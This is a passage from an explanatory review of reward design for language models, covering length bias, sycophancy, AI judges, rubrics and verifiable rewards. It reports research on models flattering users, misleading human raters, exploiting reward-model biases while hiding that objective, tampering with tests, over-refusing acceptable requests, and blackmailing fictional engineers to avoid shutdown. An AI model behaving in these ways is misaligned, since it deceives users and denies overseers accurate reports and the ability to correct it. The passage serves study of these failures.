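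Rewarding length produced repetition, and penalising repetition left answers that strayed off topic. Adding relevance to the reward fixed most of that, but the policy still gave long, varied answers to questions that needed short, consistent ones. A reward based only on relevance also failed to raise the gold reward.

Kim and Seo's results with a length reward seem to contradict those of Singhal and colleagues, but both fit the usual pattern of overoptimisation. In Kim and Seo's runs, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then declined. They point out that the earlier runs lasted at most 400 steps. The formula that Singhal and colleagues used also stopped rewarding extra words beyond a target length.

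The final reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the gold reward, which is itself only a proxy. In a second set of experiments, the policy trained directly on the gold reward model won more comparisons than the one trained on the handmade reward (44.0 against 37.2 per cent). However, training on the gold reward model cut the policy's score on other language tasks from 34.9 to 17.3, while training on the handmade reward left it unchanged. Part of the handmade reward's advantage may come from the reference answers, which an ordinary reward model does not receive.

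### Repairs for length

The simplest repair is a length penalty. When Singhal and colleagues added one to the learned reward, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty reduced the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the outputs to those of standard PPO only 44 per cent of the time. The penalty applies to useful detail as well as padding. It also does not target other superficial traits, so a policy could still raise its reward by using a confident tone or bullet points that add few words.

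Another approach is to balance the data by removing comparisons until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers fell to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than chance. The reward model had apparently learned little from that dataset except length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed (0.67 to 0.62), so a reward model can still learn to favour length from data in which longer answers have no overall advantage.

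Developers can also separate length from quality inside the reward model. In *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a reward model with two outputs, one that correlates with length and one that is as independent of it as possible, and discard the first before training the policy. This method keeps all the comparisons, but it may discard real information when longer answers are better because they are more complete.

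Causal reward models are meant to learn what makes an answer better rather than what merely accompanies better answers. Developers can train them on counterfactual pairs. For example, they might pad an answer without adding content and label the two versions as equally good, then remove a key fact and label the result as worse. This encourages the reward model to respond to the fact but not to the padding. However, developers have to think of each irrelevant trait in advance, and the rewriting must not change anything else.

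Singhal and colleagues tested a cruder form of data augmentation. They labelled a response that had lost its comparison as better than a winning response to a different prompt. The mismatched response might be long and well written, so the reward model had to learn to reward relevance. This roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT, from 0.72 to 0.35, and lowered it on the other datasets without reducing accuracy on any of them. But making the reward model less sensitive to length did not consistently improve the trained policies. Judges preferred them to standard PPO 58 per cent of the time on Stack, but only 49 per cent on WebGPT and 44 per cent on RLCD, where the answers became longer.

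### Flattery in the preference data

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98 per cent of the time when a user questioned its correct answers.

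To see whether preference data encouraged flattery, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used these features to predict which response labellers had chosen, and the predictions were right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

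Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user's claim is wrong or needs qualifying. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to grade both the validity of users' claims and how far each response agreed with them. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

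Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these weak and uneven preferences undermine the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, though the exceptions depended on the dataset. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

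Even a weak preference for agreement in the data is still some cause for concern. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59 per cent of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, a larger imbalance than the one in favour of length in WebGPT. The effect on a reward model depends largely on whether it learns when agreement is appropriate or simply learns to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets to find out.

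The researchers did observe amplification in a separate experiment with AI judges. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 10 steps, emphasising a value raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 0.3 percentage points on average compared with suppressing it. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3.0 points. The effect was modest for values chosen to produce it, but it kept growing during training.

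Optimising against a real reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues took the reward model used in training Claude 2 and used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Picking from more responses reduced some forms of flattery, but the selected responses were consistently more sycophantic than those the same reward model picked when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. Some forms of flattery also increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed too.

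### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

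This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of each change. Still, it shows how a reward can cause trouble even when it is right on average. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with a response. But adding this reward changed the balance between signals, so a flattering answer could now gain more from users' approval than it lost on the other signals.

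OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy partly because they relied on similar evidence. In a small trial, users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked the new model. OpenAI's automated tests did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

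OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in 14 models by placing a short profile of an invented user before that user's message. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 0.2 to 47.9 per cent of cases. They did so more often when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34.2 per cent on average) than when the user was open to it (14.0 per cent).

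The messages were designed to provoke flattery, so these rates do not describe ordinary use, but their wide range suggests that high rates are avoidable. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark, Beacon, on which flattery increased with capability across twelve models, possibly because more capable models are better at inferring what a user believes. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results show that a capable model can have a low rate.

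### Convincing answers that are wrong

Labellers may also reward a false answer because it convinces them, even if it does not flatter them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and produced persuasive responses that agreed with each one. Claude 2's reward model scored these above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false response higher 45 per cent of the time.

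Crowd workers, who did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Collecting more labels from people in the same position would therefore help little where errors are hard to recognise.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reward training makes this worse. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, and compared the results before and after the model was trained. Nobody had trained the model to mislead, but its answers became more convincing without becoming more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. People with more time to check might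 have caught more of the errors.

Better-informed labellers should help, since they can judge accuracy rather than rely on appearance. Kim and Seo cite earlier research in which crowd workers often judged answers by surface traits such as conciseness and specificity, while experts paid more attention to factual accuracy and completeness. They also cite evidence that an assertive style could bias people's judgements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of labellers and a better balance of valid and invalid claims in the data. The Community Alignment dataset shows a low preference for agreement, which is encouraging, but its prompts and responses also differ from those in the other datasets, so the choice of labellers may not be the cause.

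### A model that exploits biases in general

Removing biases one at a time assumes that a policy learns each one separately, but a model in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) learned something broader. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that these biases were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

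The model also exploited biases outside that group of 47. The behaviours shared only the model's belief that reward models favoured them, so Anthropic concluded that the model had learned to do whatever it believed would score highly. Further training taught the model to hide this objective when asked about it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three correctly traced its odd behaviour to reward-model biases. All three had access to the training data and found the documents that described the biases. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. One successful team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and one of its researchers found the relevant documents in 90 minutes.

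An ordinary search by meaning later found the same documents just as well. The autoencoders had an advantage when the researchers started from a strange answer, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate. Searching the data for similar text found only other recipes, but the model's internal features included some related to reward-model biases. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

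The experiment shows that a model can acquire a general habit of exploiting reward models, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Anthropic told its model what the biases were, while a model in ordinary training would have to discover them from its scores. The auditors also had an unusually easy task, because a small set of documents explained all of the model's flaws. If ordinary training did produce such a habit, correcting one of the reward model's biases, such as a preference for chocolate or length, would remove one opportunity to exploit it but leave the habit in place.

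## Rewards given by AI judges, written principles and rubrics

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long or flattering answers usually has to collect new human comparisons or rebalance the old ones. If a language model supplies the judgements instead, the developer can change a sentence in its instructions and have it relabel everything. An AI judge is also much cheaper than human labellers and can score every answer the policy writes during training.

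AI judges have the disadvantage of adding a second layer of approximation. A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels predicts what the judge would choose on behalf of human labellers, rather than what the labellers would choose themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies the key questions as how well the judge matches people and how its bias affects what the policy learns. A high match rate does not answer the second question, because training can make rare errors common.

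### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harm without any human labels showing which outputs were harmful. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, a few worked examples and a "constitution" of 16 short principles. The method had these steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to provoke harmful output, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
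2. The researchers' software drew a principle at random and asked the model to criticise its own answer accordingly.
3. The model rewrote the answer to remove the faults. It went through four rounds of criticism and revision, with a fresh draw from the principles each time.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model read both, along with a randomly drawn principle, and gave a probability that each was the better choice.
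6. A reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
7. The fine-tuned model then trained against that reward model with reinforcement learning.

The probabilities in step 5 worked much better as labels than a plain choice of A or B. But when the feedback model reasoned in writing first, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Under Bradley–Terry, a label of 60 per cent corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, while a label of 99 per cent corresponds to 4.6.

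Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But the test favoured the new method, because the researchers had told these workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the people who gave the older labels had often preferred evasive answers. The result is better evidence that a developer can change the objective without collecting new labels than that a model recognises harm better than people do.

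The written criticism was often inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced revisions that scored almost as well without it. Bai and colleagues kept it partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

### AI and human labels compared

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared human and AI labels under the same conditions, which the Anthropic experiment had not done. The researchers trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a language model. They used each reward model to train a policy much smaller than PaLM 2 Large, and people then judged the policies' outputs.

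| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human comparisons: summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| The same for helpfulness | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| The same for harmlessness | 69.7% | 72.1% |

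In direct comparisons, people showed no significant preference between the two policies on summaries or helpfulness. Both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and adjusting for length cut their win rates against it to 59 and 61 per cent. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on every task than those trained on human labels, yet the policies trained with them did as well or better. Lee and colleagues suggest that the human-trained reward models had an advantage in accuracy because their training and test labels came from the same source. On summaries, the AI labels matched human choices 78 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other an estimated 73 to 77 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the AI judge because the researchers tested it only on pairs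 where the human labeller had been confident.

They also tried removing the reward model and having the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward was the average rating, weighted by the judge's probabilities and then rescaled. A judge that put equal probability on 7 and 8 would give 7.5 before rescaling. Because the judge scores the policy's latest answers directly, there is no reward model to go out of date. When the judge was small, people preferred summaries from a policy trained this way to those from a policy trained with a reward model 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after adjusting for length.

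In the helpfulness experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the judge had no knowledge that the policy lacked. People still preferred the trained policy to the original 66 per cent of the time. This fits the explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour for the benefits of online training, that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The result is less reassuring for tasks where the model can neither write nor recognise a good answer.

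### Simple rules with fitted weights

Bai and colleagues used broad principles, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that such guidelines leave the judge too much discretion. At OpenAI, they needed a model to follow a detailed policy on which requests to refuse and how. Human labellers had filled gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. For example, some favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

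Their method divides the policy into propositions that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language". A grader model reads the response and gives the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward adds these to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

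Each $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader, either for one proposition or for a combination of them that makes a response ideal, less good or unacceptable. To fit the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a model write four responses to each prompt with chosen faults, so they already knew the correct ranking. For every pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

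Suppose the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 0.4 and a judgemental one 0.6. The order is wrong, and the loss is 1.2. A weight of −1.5 on judgemental language lowers the judgemental refusal's score to −0.9. The polite refusal is then ahead by more than 1, so the loss is zero. With about 20 features for each type of response, fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop.

Researchers on the team, who did not know which model had written each response, then judged the trained policies:

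| Safety training | No unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it treats an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. A developer who cares more about avoiding unsafe answers might choose the policy trained on human labels. The F1 score also makes the policy without safety training look better than it was. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real users, OpenAI's automatic check found no disallowed content in 69 per cent of that policy's responses, compared with 96 per cent for rule-based rewards and 99.8 per cent for human labels.

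The excessive refusals were partly due to gaps in the training data. After the first run with human labels, the policy refused every acceptable request in the test because the labellers had supplied too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers repaired the data, but the final policy still refused about 15 per cent of acceptable requests. With rules, they could specify and generate the missing examples.

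### Judges that write before they score

An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score every time, but a judge that writes a critique can write a different one each time, so a developer can spend more computation on each judgement by sampling several critiques. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge at DeepSeek from a 27-billion-parameter model. It writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

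The researchers first sampled the model's judgements of responses whose correct ranking they knew. They discarded judgements that picked the wrong response, along with prompts that the model always got right, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 when it scored the correct response highest and −1 otherwise. This reward depends only on the final scores, so a poor critique that leads to the right choice gets the same reward as a good one. On harder prompts, the researchers sometimes told the model which response was best. The model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

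In use, the judge produces several sets of principles and critiques, with the responses in a different order each time, and the software adds up the scores. A second reward model, trained to identify correct judgements, guides how the scores are combined. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that extra sampling could improve judgements more than a larger model could.

Taking a majority vote over several samples from a judge removes only the errors that vary between samples, as with an ensemble of reward models. If a judge has an independent 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly each time, a majority of nine votes is right about 90 per cent of the time. If it is always right on 70 per cent of prompts and always wrong on the others, nine votes are no better than one. Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several sampled explanations made their judge agree with people less often, though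 they used a general model that wasn't trained specifically to judge.

The quality of the principles matters too. GPT-4o chose correctly on 76.1 per cent of a set of difficult chat comparisons, and on 75.9 per cent when it wrote its own principles first. When it used only principles that had led to correct scores, it reached 77.8 per cent. For Gemma-2-27B, a weaker open model, the corresponding figures were 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 per cent. The researchers needed the correct answers to select these principles, so the experiment shows how much good principles can help, but not how to find them when the answers are unknown.

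The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges that write critiques typically outperform judges that only give scores, when both are built on the same model, in some reasoning tasks, especially choosing among several answers. The critique-writing judges are also slower, which matters when training requires a judgement on every sample.

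### Rubrics as rewards

OpenAI's propositions applied to whole categories of request, but a rubric can list what a good answer to a single prompt should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025) used such rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A stronger model read each question with a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

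A judge then decides whether the response meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when it meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. A rubric with a single criterion, such as matching a known answer, is the same as a program-checked reward. Even with sensible weights, several optional criteria can outweigh an essential one. Four optional criteria together weigh 1.2, so an answer that meets all four but lacks an essential fact scores higher than one that includes the fact but meets none of them.

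In the alternative version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Compared with a judge that gave an overall score without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria for every prompt did worse, because it missed what each question required.

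Gunjal and colleagues also varied the source of the criteria, using part of HealthBench for training and another part for testing:

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

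A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points on their own, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that even the weakest rubric method significantly beats a judge with a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, and the same small model, GPT-4o mini, was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning what this judge rewards. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to explain that way, since its questions have fixed answers.

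The most serious weakness of a rubric is what it leaves out. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's minor burn, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a clean, non-stick dressing | 1 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
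| **Score** | **10** | **10** | **9** |

Answer A also recommends treating the pain with aspirin, which can cause a rare but life-threatening illness in children. No criterion mentions medicines, so A scores 10 out of 10 and training favours it over B, which is safe. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7. A fifth criterion with a weight of 5, "avoids unsafe medicines", would reduce A to 10 out of 15 and raise B to 14 out of 15, but the rubric's writer would have to anticipate the problem. A judge that gives an overall score could notice the aspirin without such a criterion, but it would also be freer to reward things that no criterion mentions, such as a confident tone.

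Later work has changed both the judge and the criteria. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) acted as its own judge, comparing its answers against general criteria, rules against known exploits and criteria written by people. Its developers kept updating its judging with results from tasks that a program could check. This ties its judgments to outside evidence, but skill at judging mathematics may not carry over to essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with program-checked rewards for closed ones did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues,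 2026) uses rubrics guided by subject experts to train agents.

### How judges fail

The order of two answers can change an AI judge's choice. Lee and colleagues showed each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. In 18 per cent of pairs, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, which meant choosing a different answer each time. The figure was 21 per cent for a smaller version and 56 per cent for the smallest. In these pairs, the largest model nearly always chose the answer shown first, while the smaller ones nearly always chose the one shown second.

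Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two results. If the judge gives the first position a probability of 0.7 both times, each answer averages 0.5, so averaging removes position bias from the label but may leave no information about which answer is better. A judge that scores one answer at a time avoids this problem.

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote or that resembles its own. It is harder to measure than position bias, since a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Human ratings can separate the two. In Lee and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and human raters confirmed the improvement. Ratings from the same judge could not have shown whether the policy was more helpful or only matched the judge's preferences better.

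Policies also learn to add stock text that earns reward. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their model became overly harsh or added the same emotional reassurance to most answers to hostile prompts. Lee and colleagues' policies often ended summaries with meaningless punctuation or spaces, whether they were trained on human or AI labels. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed these characters before people rated the summaries.

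Yulai Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models judging responses against a known solution often marked a response correct when it consisted only of punctuation or a generic opening phrase. A policy that discovers such a response can earn reward without solving the problem.

### Making judges harder to exploit

In adversarial training, developers collect responses that fool the judge, label them as failures and train the judge on them. Zhao and colleagues did this with answers cut off after their opening words, which made their judge much more resistant to empty responses. The method works best when developers can describe the exploit and generate many examples of it, and is less effective against exploits that nobody has found yet.

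Writing a new rubric for each prompt makes it harder for a policy to score well on every prompt with the same formula. Developers can also hide the rubric from the policy so that it cannot copy the criteria into its answer. But a policy trained on enough scores can still learn from them what the rubrics tend to reward. A stronger precaution is to keep a second rubric or judge out of training and use it to detect overoptimisation.

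Human spot checks can show whether the judge applies its instructions correctly. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader was right 93.6 per cent of the time on this set. Because the researchers tuned the instructions on these responses, the grader may be less accurate on new ones, and its accuracy may fall further as the policy changes. Random checks can also miss a rare exploit. If an exploit appears in 1 per cent of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example. Checking the highest-scoring recent answers is more likely to find it.

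Human labels can also correct the reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes 2026 work that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones, and gives conditions under which the result recovers human preferences. Simply pooling the two is not enough. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting policy did no better than one whose reward model was trained on human labels alone.

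### Whether written principles make the objective clearer

Bai and colleagues argue that a list of principles is easier to examine than tens of thousands of preference labels, because nobody can summarise the labels' combined effect. They also argue that any assistant follows some principles, even if these are hidden or implicit. Writing the principles down lets people outside the company object to specific ones.

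The opposing argument is that the ambiguity moves from the labels into the judge. "Choose the less harmful response" does not define harm, so the judge uses whatever definition it learned in training. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, changing the number of principles had no significant effect on the revised answers' harmlessness scores. This could mean that the model relied mainly on its existing idea of harm. But many of the principles were similar, so adding more may have changed little. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to improve the model's behaviour, which suggests that the wording has some influence.

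More specific rules reduce the judge's discretion without removing it. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on their propositions, and average accuracy rose from 43.8 per cent for the smallest to 93.6 per cent for the largest. The same rules can therefore produce very different rewards, depending on which model applies them. Specific rules also require somebody to settle the difficult questions beforehand, and Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have already agreed on what to refuse and how.

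Written principles make the developers' stated intentions clearer, but whether they make the reward clearer depends on how consistently a judge applies them. Developers can measure this by giving the same cases to several judges and to people. Disagreement over whether a response contains an apology suggests a faulty grader or a vague instruction, but disagreement over whether it is harmful may reflect a conflict of values that better wording cannot resolve.

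### Teaching the reasons behind the behaviour

A principle can also serve as training material, to teach the model why some actions are better than others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong an average of 22 per cent of the time across three invented scenarios, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

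They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. Selecting examples with Anthropic's reward model worked even less well, apparently because the reward model did not judge conduct in such situations well. The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these examples still declined every temptation, but it explained why more often. After training on them, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

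Those examples closely resembled the test. A more demanding experiment used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. After training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model had a rate of about 1 per cent, which matched the result from some 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. It also did better than with those examples on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Nearly all of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for the model. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

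In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behaved well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmlessness.

The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions also stressed openness, respect for rules and deference to people, and the better answers may have differed in several ways. Most of these experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so the model was shown reasons in examples and was not rewarded for stating them. A rubric criterion such as "explains its ethical reasons" could lead to the same kind of boilerplate that Bai and colleagues saw. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim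 that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it, and they say that developers still need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

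## Rewards from automatic checks such as tests and known answers

For some tasks, a program can judge responses by comparing an answer with a known one or running tests on code. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the usual objective with its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a check that gives a fixed reward for a correct response and zero for any other. They used this approach for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check, such as writing a reply without capital letters.

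*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took the method much further. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model received one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models because a policy may hack them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra computing power and complicates the process. For the final R1, DeepSeek still used reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness on general prompts, where no program could check the answer.

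A fixed checking program does not go out of date as the policy changes, but its mistakes remain. It also needs something to check against, so the method is limited to problems with an accessible answer or specification, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey of reward models for reasoning.

### Comparing answers within a group

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward takes the place of the prediction that PPO gets from its value model:

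$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and every token in the answer receives it. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The size of the push depends on how many of the eight succeed:

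| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces rare successes most strongly, which helps the policy learn from hard problems, but it reinforces rare cheats just as strongly. If seven honest attempts fail and the eighth passes by tampering with the test, the tampering gets +2.65. Training therefore reinforces cheating most on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

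A group in which every answer fails teaches the policy nothing. If it solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, a study of agents that write code and do office work, therefore ration the attempts. For most kinds of task, they spend 20 per cent on tasks that the model has never solved, 60 per cent on tasks it has solved at least once, and 20 per cent on tasks from earlier stages of training. Within the middle pool, the weight of a task with a recent success rate of $\hat p$ is

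$$w=\exp\left[-\frac{(\hat p-0.25)^2}{2\times 0.25^2}\right]$$

A task that the model solves a quarter of the time has a weight of 1, and one it always solves has a weight of 0.01. The researchers sampled the office tasks evenly instead, because those tasks gave partial credit, so attempts earned different rewards even when none fully succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues' full method raised a 27-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 43.6 to 54.2, and then to 60.1 after a second stage with more tasks. Separate comparisons suggested that the sampling rule made learning more efficient. They calculated each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other seven answers from its own reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +0.86 and each wrong one gets −0.29. If only one is correct,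 it gets only +1, and if all eight are wrong, they still get zero.

### What a check leaves out

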